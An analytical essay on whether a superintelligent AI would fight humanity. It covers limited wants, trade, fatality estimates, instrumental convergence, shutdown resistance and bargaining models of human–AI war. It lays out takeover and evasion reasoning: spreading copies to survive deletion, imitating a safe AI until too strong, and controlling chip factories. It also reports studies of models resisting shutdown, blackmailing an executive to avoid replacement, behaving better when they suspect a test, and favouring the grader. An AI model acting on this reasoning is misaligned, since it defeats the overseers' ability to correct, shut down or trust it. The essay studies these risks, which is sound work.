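Limited wants could also prevent a war by making a takeover not worth the risk. Suppose people give the machine in the formula ten gigawatts in return for its work, which makes it 91 percent satisfied. If it tried to seize the Sun, with a 90 percent chance of succeeding and a 10 percent chance of ending up with nothing, it would be 90 percent satisfied on average. It would therefore rather keep the job, whereas a machine that valued every watt equally would take the gamble.

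The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Rob Wiblin, similarly proposes that companies train AIs to be very averse to risk, and pay them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider granting an AI's unintended wishes when they take little to satisfy, because refusing would needlessly turn a partner into an opponent.

These ideas are sensible, but they have to work for nearly every powerful machine. If ten machines are content with ten gigawatts each and an eleventh wants all of the Sun's power, the eleventh will build a shell around the Sun unless somebody stops it. Even a machine that needed only a few solar systems could make the Earth uninhabitable while building the ships to reach them.

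### Trading for a living

People might not need a machine to care about them if they had something to trade with it. Economists have a well-known argument that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
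|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both. But in the time it takes Freedonia to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5 in the time it takes to make a hot dog of its own. Sylvania therefore gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes, and economists say it has a *comparative advantage* in hot dogs. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, or two buns per hot dog, both countries get the meals they want and work fewer hours.

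Freedonia still gains from trade if it becomes a thousand times faster at making both hot dogs and buns. Each hot dog it makes still means making 2.25 fewer buns, but it can get one from Sylvania for two buns. A large difference in speed therefore doesn't make trade pointless by itself.

But the example assumes the Sylvanians keep their kitchens and fields. Suppose a family lives on a farm that earns $20 a day, and a machine could earn $200 a day by covering the farm with solar panels. If the family rents the land, the owner will rent it to the machine instead. If the family owns the land, it can charge the machine a good rent and live comfortably, provided someone still sells food and someone can make the machine pay. As Yudkowsky says, Europeans in America didn't always find trading with Native Americans more profitable than taking their land.

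People without land would have to live on their wages. A machine won't pay a person more for a job than it would spend doing the job itself. If it can sort as many parts for a cent's worth of electricity as a person can sort in a day, the person's daily wage is at most a cent. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage shows who should do which task to get the most output, but not whether anyone earns enough to live on. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, which is more hopeful about human work, also concedes that the principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

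What happened to horses could happen to humans. A horse could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but its work was no longer worth its hay and pasture. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960, and most of the horses that remain are there because people like them. Soares adds that a capable enough machine could take a human apart and build a better trading partner from the same atoms. A machine that can get atoms elsewhere would gain little by doing this, but it could just as well build the better partner on the human's land.

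Some LessWrong readers thought this argument gives too little weight to law. They pointed out that workers earn far more than $77 from billionaires, and that small countries with hardly any army mostly trade with their neighbours in peace. Machines might likewise get rich within existing property law and leave human property alone. Others replied that once machines produced everything and humans merely collected rent, the machines would all gain by agreeing to stop paying. Human ownership would then depend entirely on people's ability to enforce it or the machines' willingness to respect it.

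### How many people would die

Christiano thinks the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people is closer to 50 percent than 99 percent. He thinks a machine might kill us for resources out of pure indifference, but he considers three other causes more likely. AIs fighting each other might seize what people need, a weak AI might kill people to win power, or an AI might have a goal incompatible with our survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

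*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* breaks down its own guess about fatalities by cause. The guess applies only if AIs that defy their developers seize practically all power, and it counts any drastic change to people's minds without their consent as death.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die | 15 percent |
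| A wish to kill or alter people | 8 percent chance that many people die | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself | About 25 percent of people on average | 5 percent |

He puts the total chance of extinction at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

or about half.

His estimate for industrial expansion depends mainly on whether the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance of this at 85 percent, either because they care about people or because someone would compensate them for it. But he sees a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or in a race. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 percent that a slight motive saves us. He raises this a little to allow for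 stronger concern and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

He later became gloomier. In a comment under the essay, he gave a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough to spend even one ten-billionth of their resources on us. He gave a 75 percent chance that they could expect a reward for sparing us, but only if they care about such bargains and nobody offers more for some other outcome. His estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people rose from about 25 percent to 35 percent, and his estimate of the chance that it causes near-extinction rose from 15 percent to 25 percent.

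These numbers are one person's guesses, and he calls the essay low-effort and the topic very speculative. They are still more useful than a bare claim that machines would or wouldn't kill us, because readers can see which step they disagree with. Someone who thinks AIs will have no concern for people, and that nobody will reward them for sparing us, would reject the 85 percent figure and expect nearly everyone to die.

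Competition could also mean that machines that do care about people would lose a lot by sparing them. Christiano points out that expanding a couple of days sooner gains machines as a group almost nothing, but can let one of them take a much larger share from its rivals. If a short lead would raise a machine's final share of the universe from 50 to 60 percent, giving up that lead to protect people would lose it a tenth of the universe. That is six billion times what a machine with no rivals would lose from a month's delay.

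## Reasons to act against humans without wanting what they have

A machine with no rivals and no use for our land or sunlight might still have a reason to act against us, because we can switch it off. Premise 1 of the argument for peace allows for this if we count the machine's own survival as a resource. The argument then depends on premise 4 to establish that humans are too slow to endanger the machine.

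### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay switched on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument using a robot that only plays chess. Omohundro (2008) warned that, unless its designers were very careful, even this robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and grab resources. His reasoning about shutdown has four steps:

1. The robot chooses whichever action it expects to win it the most games.
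2. If someone switches it off, it wins no more games.
3. The robot can foresee this, and some of its actions affect whether it happens.
4. It therefore prefers actions that keep it running, unless they cost it more games than they save.

The argument doesn't require the robot to fear death or enjoy being alive. It also works if the robot's goal is calculating digits of pi or curing malaria instead of playing chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the logic to friends, although adults in his audiences have stood up red in the face to object.

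The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this as *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pairs it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both are right, we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing what it ultimately wants. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because a means can be common without any urge behind it, as when most people file tax returns though few feel a drive to.

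By the same logic, a machine has reason to protect its goals. If people retrain a chess robot to play draughts, it will win fewer games of chess. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he doesn't want people to die. Bostrom thinks goals may matter more than survival to software, because it can make exact copies of itself. A machine might not mind people switching off one copy if a thousand others carried on with the same goal, but it would mind people retraining every copy.

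One exception is that a machine might give itself a desire for revenge, and let its enemies see it, in order to deter them, an idea that *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) credits to Carl Shulman. Bostrom adds a more cooperative example, in which an agent makes keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

Step 1 is the easiest step to doubt, because it assumes that the robot values things only by how they affect its chess. Omohundro argues that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove any inconsistency in its preferences, because inconsistency is wasteful. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without being any better off. But a machine can have consistent preferences and still care about several things. A robot that wants to win at chess, but wants even more to obey its owner,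 can let the owner switch it off without being inconsistent.

Omohundro doubts that adding a wish of this kind would be enough. He imagines designers who make a machine feel revulsion at changing its own code, and expects it to work around the revulsion, perhaps by building a second machine to make the change. That would be likely if the designers had only added a dislike of one action to a machine that still wanted the result. It is less likely if the machine cares about what its owner wants, since building a second machine to defy the owner would also conflict with that goal.

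### People as a threat

People could threaten a machine's plans by cutting its power, retraining it or building a rival. If *q* is the chance that they stop it and *L* is the share of its future that it would lose, then

expected loss = *q* × *L*.

If *L* is everything and *q* is only 1 percent, the machine expects to lose a hundredth of all it could ever achieve. That is about 22 million times what it would lose by leaving a hole in its solar collectors for the Earth's sunlight. Christiano thinks a faint concern for humans might lead the machine to leave us our sunlight, but such a concern could easily be too weak to outweigh a danger this large.

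But the machine might not attack, because an attack could fail and would alarm people who had been leaving it alone. If it has a 1 percent chance of being stopped when it works quietly and a 5 percent chance when it attacks, it does better to work quietly. It could also reduce the risk of being stopped without violence, such as by making itself useful or moving to hardware that people don't control. If it cared about us even slightly, it would also have a reason to choose the least harmful method that worked.

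Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) quotes Omohundro on how a robot that expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it gains a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. The article concludes that the more logical a robot is, the more likely it is to fight you to the death, but a logical robot that expected to lose wouldn't start the fight. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that such a machine might instead imitate a safe one until it was too powerful to destroy. The dangerous period is therefore when the machine can probably win but people could still do it serious harm. A weaker machine has a reason to behave well, and one that people can no longer hurt has little to gain by attacking them in self-defence.

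Soares thinks the danger from people would last longer than this, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first even if its builders weren't. He asks why a machine would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear, and expects it to find killing people easier than watching all of them or protecting everything it owns from whatever they build next.

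This is a serious problem for premise 4. A rival machine could think as fast as the first, so it doesn't matter how slow its makers are. But Soares probably overstates how hard it would be to watch the makers. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few factories in the world make the best chips. A machine that controlled those factories could prevent rivals without killing anyone. People would certainly count that as an act against them, and might fight to get the factories back.

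Švedić draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same danger, since he thinks attempts to control the machines would give them a motive for conflict they would otherwise lack. Hot Air's quotation partly supports him, because the robot's reason to stop the roboticist depends on expecting the roboticist to keep trying. Threatening a machine that has done nothing wrong could therefore be a serious mistake.

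However, giving up control wouldn't remove the motive completely. People who promised never to touch the switch could change their minds, and a machine with a goal they would hate has good reason to expect them to. People who gave up control would also lose the chance to correct such a machine. Švedić's advice works best for machines with harmless goals, but people usually want an off switch because they aren't sure which machines have harmless goals.

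### How speed changes the threat

A fast machine would see most attacks coming a long time ahead. The table gives rough times for several things people might do, and how long each would seem to the machine at a speed ratio of 10,000.

| Action | Calendar time | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a switch | Half a second | 1.4 hours |
| Walking 20 metres to a server | 15 seconds | 1.7 days |
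| A missile crossing an ocean | 30 minutes | 7 months |
| Building a rival machine | 2 years | 20,000 years |

But a warning is useful only if the machine can act on it. A large AI model might take up a terabyte, and sending that over a fast connection of ten gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. A technician walking to the server would arrive long before the copy was complete. The machine would have almost two days of thinking time while the technician approached, but could do little except send messages and operate whatever locks and alarms it was already connected to.

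A fast machine therefore has to prepare before anyone stands up. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that machines would spread copies of themselves over a wide area, so that losing one would matter less. Suppose that people have a 90 percent chance of finding and deleting each copy, and that the chances are independent. With one copy, they remove the machine nine times out of ten. With 20 copies, the chance that they find every one is

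0.9<sup>20</sup> = 0.12.

To do better, people would have to search data centres in many countries at once. Negotiating that might take months, which would be thousands of years of machine time. Slowness therefore handicaps humans much more when many of them have to act together than when one person is standing beside the only copy.

A machine cannot think while it is switched off, however fast it is when running. People can then spend a year examining and retraining it, and it cannot respond. This makes the first shutdown especially important to both sides.

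Premise 4 is therefore false for a machine that runs on a few computers guarded by people. It becomes more plausible as the machine spreads and gains its own power supply. But factories and power stations take years to build, so the period in which people could still hurt the machine might be very long relative to its speed of thought.

### What the theorems show

The chess robot example shows at most that staying switched on is useful for many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this is much weaker than showing that machines would pursue survival or power, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

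In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had drawn a far stronger conclusion, that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He noted that humans might be threats to it as well as raw material. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests whether that conclusion follows if we know nothing about what the machine wants. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives each possible outcome a random score for how much Sia would like it. The scores are independent, have the same average and are as likely to be above it as below it. Sia then chooses the action with the highest expected score.

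If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, each is exactly as likely to be the better one. This holds even if one action is to stay switched on and the other is to shut down. When there are three or more actions, the most predictable ones have a slight advantage. If the random scores follow a bell curve, the spread of an action's expected score is proportional to

√(*p*<sub>1</sub>² + *p*<sub>2</sub>² + …),

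where each *p* is the probability of one outcome. An action with a certain outcome has a relative spread of 1, and one with two equally likely outcomes has a spread of 0.71. A wide spread makes an action more likely to be the best of the lot, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect is modest: in one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances of choosing three actions are 38, 33 and 29 percent. And he doubts that it would favour killing humans, since the result of an attack would depend on how they responded.

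Gallow finds stronger effects when one choice leads to others. Suppose that Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are *n* prizes and Sia's scores for them all come from the same distribution, then

chance of waiting on the first day = 1 − 1/*n*,

because the first prize is the best only one time in *n*. With ten prizes, Sia waits 90 percent of the time. This looks like a reason to avoid shutdown, which ends all further choices. But Gallow points out that liking choices isn't the same as liking safety. If Sia could either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and surviving meant facing the same choice again, a taste for further choices would favour playing.

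He also finds that Sia would often protect its own goals. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and choose freely between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two random scores, while changing them gives it only one. If all three scores come from the same distribution, keeping its desires gives the higher score two times out of three.

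Gallow concludes that these tendencies at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. However, purely random scores make Sia a strange agent, because it might score two worlds very differently when they differ only in the position of one pebble. A machine that wanted paperclips would give similar scores to worlds with similar numbers of paperclips, and survival would usually help it reach the better ones. Some critics also object that nothing in Gallow's examples closely resembles acquiring a resource, which makes many later actions more effective. His results are a good reply to anyone who claims to know nothing about a machine's goals and still expects disaster, but they are less relevant to machines with ordinary goals.

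Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of Bostrom's thesis. He defines power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. His agents also have random goals, but he assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be favoured, that no set of values is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

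If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the additional lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival. Destroying an agent leaves just one lottery, which the agent could roughly reproduce by surviving and doing nothing. Survival also gives it other options, and therefore more power.

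This conflicts with Gallow's result mainly because Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. Gallow's Sia might care whether it was switched off or sat still, even if everything else turned out the same. Tarsney accepts that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, so no one can be certain what it would choose. But if we know nothing about the agent, he thinks it is equally likely to be attracted to power for its own sake.

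His theorems don't help with most real choices, which open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, a machine can rule out any one of them, leaving a 50 percent chance of each of the others. In another, it can give any one outcome a 60 percent chance, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. The table shows the expected value of each position to two machines.

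| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two of the three outcomes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Likes only one | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The machine that is easy to please wants to avoid the single bad outcome, while the one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the single good one. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would predict every machine's choice. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all positions and predict what random agents will choose.

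The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that at least as good as its present position. Whether it would take a risk to get it depends on how satisfied it already is. A machine content with ten gigawatts, for example, would rather keep its job than gamble on seizing the Sun. Tarsney thinks his results may predict rather little in a crowded world where no single party can hope for absolute power.

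He also points out that more power for one party needn't mean less for another. If friends are so deferential that each would accept any pizza topping another suggests, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power leads to conflict when the parties want different things and nobody will defer. Machines and humans may well be in that position, but we can't say so until we learn something about what they want.

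Thorstad mainly criticizes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model a machine as moving between states, one of which is shutdown. Because shutdown leads nowhere else, most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states make avoiding it the best choice. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states in which the machine does something harmless like counting sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method of counting, most machines would go to Dreamland. So either Dreamland gives us an easy way to make machines safe, or counting states is a poor way to predict what machines will do.

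This is a good objection to the counting, but it doesn't help much against the chess robot example, because the robot can work out that counting sheep won't win it a game. Thorstad's other objection applies more widely. He would far rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and that preference isn't a matter of luck. Listing more crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, a trained machine's values aren't drawn at random, so we may learn little about the machine from a fact about most possible values.

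He may be right, but the argument then depends on how well training works. Thorstad is optimistic, partly because he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could give the right answer, but a model can describe good conduct and still behave badly.

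Developers could also try to prevent the problem through training. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, by Thornley, Roman and colleagues, proposes training agents to pursue their goals well for however long they run, without preferring longer or shorter runs. The method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. This worked for simple agents moving around small grids. If it worked for a superintelligence, step 4 of Omohundro's argument would fail, because the machine would not prefer a longer run.

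### Goals that collide without scarcity

In the cases so far, the machine acts against humans only to protect its plans, whatever they are. Some plans would bring it into direct conflict with humans, no matter how much energy and matter there was to share.

Some goals involve humans directly. The machines in *With Folded Hands* want only to protect people, so they can't leave them alone. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, which Thorstad quotes, a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives tumours to every living person so that it can test millions of drugs. Neither machine needs anything people own, and neither could pursue its goal on an asteroid. Švedić's argument that machines would thrive elsewhere therefore doesn't address goals of this kind.

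Curiosity might not give an AI a reason to keep humans. Schmidhuber has proposed giving AIs the goal of finding simple explanations for what they observe, and expects them to value humans because humans produce science and art. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, replies that such an AI could get far more of what it wanted without us. It could build devices that each turn a short number into a long, complicated-looking stream of data and then reveal the number, giving the AI a puzzle with a simple explanation. The example doesn't show that a curious AI would harm people.

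People might also resist a machine on principle. If a machine wanted to end the killing of animals for food and offered everyone equally good meat grown from cells for free, many people would accept, but some would fight for the right to farm as their grandparents did. Others might object to any law that a machine imposed, even one they would have voted for. French Catholics and Protestants fought eight wars between 1562 and 1598, and religion was a large part of the reason. If premise 1 is about material resources, wars like these are counterexamples to it.

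Collisions of this kind are more likely if Schmidhuber was right in 2011 to predict that many users would give AIs many different goals. In XiXiDu's interview he also said how good values would be defined once the AIs had competed: "The survivors will define this in hindsight". One reader agreed with the forecast but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't concluded that nobody should publish the recipe for such AIs. Another thought the forecast contradicted Schmidhuber's view that an AI would probably one day improve itself to a massively superhuman level within hours or days, because the first AI to do that might take over before it had any competitors.

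Competition, if there is any, may favour goals that nobody chose. Yudkowsky and colleagues expect evolutionary pressure to produce AIs that would rather spend resources on reproducing than on supporting humans. Selection can also produce the intended result in unwelcome ways. *Taking the AI's Perspective* describes a late-1970s experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade and his colleagues bred groups of beetles for slow population growth. Some beetles became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some developed a taste for eating larvae, but they didn't learn to eat less.

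For now, people decide which AIs to copy and which to delete, so selection favours the ones people like. This should make AIs friendlier to people, as it did with dogs, but it also favours AIs that only seem likeable.

### What current models do

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models act on such reasons. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave 13 models simple tasks on a computer and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the tasks. In the worst case, a model interfered 97 percent of the time despite being explicitly told not to.

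This looks much like Omohundro's chess robot, which also resists shutdown because it has something left to do. But the models may have been unsure which instruction mattered more. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 when it was told to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 and made it clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. The models they tested no longer resisted. The results show that a model can put finishing a trivial task ahead of allowing shutdown, but they are weak evidence of a wish to survive.

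Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is more troubling because the models acted against a particular person. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and access to a fictional firm's email. The models then learned that the firm planned to replace them, that its plans now conflicted with their goal, or both. In the best-known scenario, a model could protect itself by blackmailing the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more contrived scenario, most of the models were willing to let the executive die.

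The executive had nothing that the models wanted, but was in the way. The researchers had deliberately left the models few harmless alternatives and knew of no case of this kind in real use, so the percentages are little evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. But the results do weaken Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, because they show that models trained on a vast amount of human moral writing can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it.

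Such tests are hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. In the same study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it said it was a test. A more capable model might recognise nearly every test and behave well in all of them.

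Some of these reasons may come from training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

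A wish to please the grader is harmless as long as the grader rewards what people want. But a machine that cared only about its score could do better by taking control of the grading. Omohundro gave the simple example of a chess robot that increases its recorded number of wins without playing any games. People would try to stop a machine that did this, because they want the work done, and the machine would then have a reason to keep them away from the record. In the experiment, more of this kind of training moved o3 in that direction, but the experiment doesn't show that o3 would go that far.

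None of these tests involved a mind much faster than a person. The models in the first two are also more than a year old, and their goals came mostly from a few lines of instructions, not from their own plans. The results are mainly evidence about premise 1, because they show that a machine can act against people without competing with them for anything material. They are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

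A higher speed ratio would mainly change how much a machine could do before anyone noticed. If a person checks on a machine once an hour, a machine that works 20 times as fast as a human can do 20 hours of human work between checks. At a ratio of 10,000, it can do nearly 14 months of nonstop human work. A second machine could do the checking at the same speed, but people would then need a reason to trust it.

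## When a dispute would become a war

A machine and a group of humans could want incompatible things without fighting over them. Countries often quarrel about borders, tariffs and fishing grounds, but few of those quarrels end in war, since a war destroys part of what both sides want. In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon asked why two sides that both know fighting is wasteful would ever fight, instead of agreeing on roughly the division that a war would produce.

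### The room for a deal

In Fearon's bargaining model, two parties, A and B, dispute a resource worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share *d* of the resource. A can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Neither will accept a deal that gives it less than that, so A's share *x* must satisfy

*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ *x* ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

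The divisions between these limits make up the *bargaining range*. If the two sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the resource, A's share can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Whatever the odds, the width of the range equals *d*, the fraction of the resource a war would destroy.

| Machine's chance of winning | Share a war destroys | What a deal could leave humans |
|---|---|---|
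| 50 percent | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 90 percent | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.099 to 0.109 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

Bad odds reduce the share humans can hope for, but they don't narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. The range does narrow if the machine could win with few losses. In the last row, the two sides would have to agree on the humans' share to within a thousandth of the resource, so a small mistake could leave them with no deal.

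The model also shows that a reason to fight isn't enough to explain a war. Suppose a machine holds a tenth of the resource and has a 90 percent chance of winning all of it. War would give it 0.72 on average, so by Švedić's condition it should fight. But humans would average only 0.08 from that war, so both sides would do better if humans let the machine have 0.8 and kept 0.2.

Some things are hard to divide, such as an off switch, which either works or doesn't. But one side can often compensate the other with something else. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024) mentions that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. Similarly, people who insisted on keeping an off switch could offer the machine more computing time in return.

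### When one side is too strong to bargain with

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI. He considers only machines that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker machines would pose little danger. Much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us, and their getting rid of people who couldn't resist would not count as war.

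In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib make the same restriction. They suggest that a machine thinking trillions of times faster than people might need nothing from them and risk nothing by attacking them. But speed alone doesn't give that power to a machine that runs on a few computers guarded by people. A machine would have no reason to bargain only if it were almost sure it could win with weapons that used few of its resources, and before people could wreck the factories and power stations it wanted.

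Even if the machine is certain to win, the model allows a deal that leaves humans anything from nothing to *d*. If war would destroy a billionth of everything the machine could have, humans could in principle keep up to a billionth, which is about twice the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth. But the machine would offer that only while people could still do the damage, and it might find a way to disarm them with smaller losses.

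Machines would also have to act together to fight a war. Goldstein thinks they might start by going on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money and fund their own police. Or they might fight a civil war without forming a government, as many human rebels have done.

### Disagreeing about who would win

If war is so wasteful, something must stop the parties from finding a deal. One possibility is that they disagree about the odds. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p*<sub>A</sub> and B puts A's chance at *p*<sub>B</sub>, a deal is possible only if

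*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *d* / (1 − *d*).

If a war would destroy a fifth of the resource (*d* = 0.2), a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of the machine's chance of winning differ by no more than 25 percentage points. Suppose the machine puts its chance at 70 percent and humans put it at 40 percent. The machine will accept no less than 0.56 of the resource, but humans will give it at most 0.52, so they can't reach a deal. If a war would destroy only a hundredth of the resource, a disagreement of just over one percentage point is enough to rule out a deal.

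Goldstein expects humans and machines to disagree widely about who would win a war. Nobody can convert a machine's exam score into its chance of winning, and nobody has fought such a war before. Biological weapons that kill soldiers don't affect software, and a conflict over computer networks would look little like past wars over land. He adds that machines make decisions much faster than humans, and that it is hard to say how this affects the chance of victory.

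How much speed helps probably depends on the kind of fight. A speed ratio of 10,000 could be decisive in a contest between hackers, but it would help much less in defending a besieged data centre that is running out of diesel. If a war involved both, two honest analysts could easily differ by more than 25 percentage points on the odds of winning.

A fast machine could study the question for 27 subjective years each day. That would help it work out what followed from what it already knew, but it couldn't learn by thinking alone whether people had hidden a second off switch in a basement. People would also have little reason to trust the machine's calculations about its own strength.

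Humans may also be overconfident. Goldstein expects that many people will think of machines as docile tools and put their own chance of winning at 100 percent. If *d* is 0.2, people who believed that would concede at most 20 percent of the resource. A machine with only a 30 percent chance of winning would accept no less than 24 percent, so even a fairly weak machine might fight.

Talking doesn't necessarily fix this, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Suppose that each side has some strength that only it knows about, which could move the chance of victory by up to 30 percentage points, and that every level is equally likely. Baliga and Sjöström prove that under any method of negotiating

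chance of war ≥ 1/2 − *c* / *s*,

where *c* is what a war would cost both sides together and *s* is the sum of the two possible swings. If *c* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.6, the chance of war is at least one in six. Strong parties want a larger share, and weak ones would claim to be strong if claiming were free. The only way for a strong party to be believed is to turn down offers that a weak one would take, and to run the risk of war that comes with refusing.

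A machine could try to prove its strength, but doing so can reduce that strength. For example, if it reveals a flaw that would let it shut down the power grid, engineers will fix the flaw.

### Attacking a rival before it grows

Two sides that agree about the odds can still fight because of a *commitment problem*, in which both prefer a deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it. Goldstein thinks this is likely if machines are quickly becoming stronger.

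Suppose that humans and a machine divide a resource worth 1 now and another worth 1 later. The machine has a 10 percent chance of winning a war now and will have a 95 percent chance later. A war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and whoever wins now also gets the later resource. If humans fight now, they can expect

0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44.

If humans make peace, the most they can get now is the whole resource, worth 1. Later the machine will expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 from war and will accept no less, which leaves humans 0.24. Their best deal is therefore worth 1.24 in total, and they do better by attacking.

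Both sides would prefer a deal in which the machine took nothing now and only 0.4 later. Humans would get 1.6 in total and the machine 0.4, whereas a war now would give the machine 0.16. But once the machine was stronger, nothing would force it to keep a promise to settle for 0.4.

A *preventive* attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. Thucydides thought that Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power made the Peloponnesian War inevitable, and some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia from catching up.

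In general, if the machine's chance of winning rises from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, humans do better by attacking when

*p*<sub>2</sub> − 2*p*<sub>1</sub> > 2*d* / (1 − *d*).

If war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake (*d* = 0.2), humans facing a machine with a 10 percent chance of winning would have reason to attack preventively only if that chance were going to rise above 70 percent. If war would destroy more than about 27 percent, humans would be better off making peace even if the machine's chance of winning were about to reach 95 percent.

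Whether the machine's rise is sudden also matters. If the same total is divided into ten shorter rounds and the machine's chance of winning climbs from 10 to 95 percent in equal steps, the machine can demand the most about halfway through, when it could expect 0.46 from fighting for what remains. Humans can therefore get up to 1.54 from peace, more than the 1.44 they would get from war. The machine ends up just as strong, but humans get most of the resource while it gains strength.

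Goldstein worries about sudden rises in machines' power for two reasons. Models have sometimes gone from failing a task to doing it well after a modest increase in training, and machines that improve their own design could speed up each further improvement. The first reason is weaker, because a model can suddenly improve at one task without a similar gain in military strength.

Some deals would themselves shift power. If people agree to remove an off switch, or to let a machine improve itself, the machine gets stronger and can then demand more. Baliga and Sjöström call the general problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, only to have them return.

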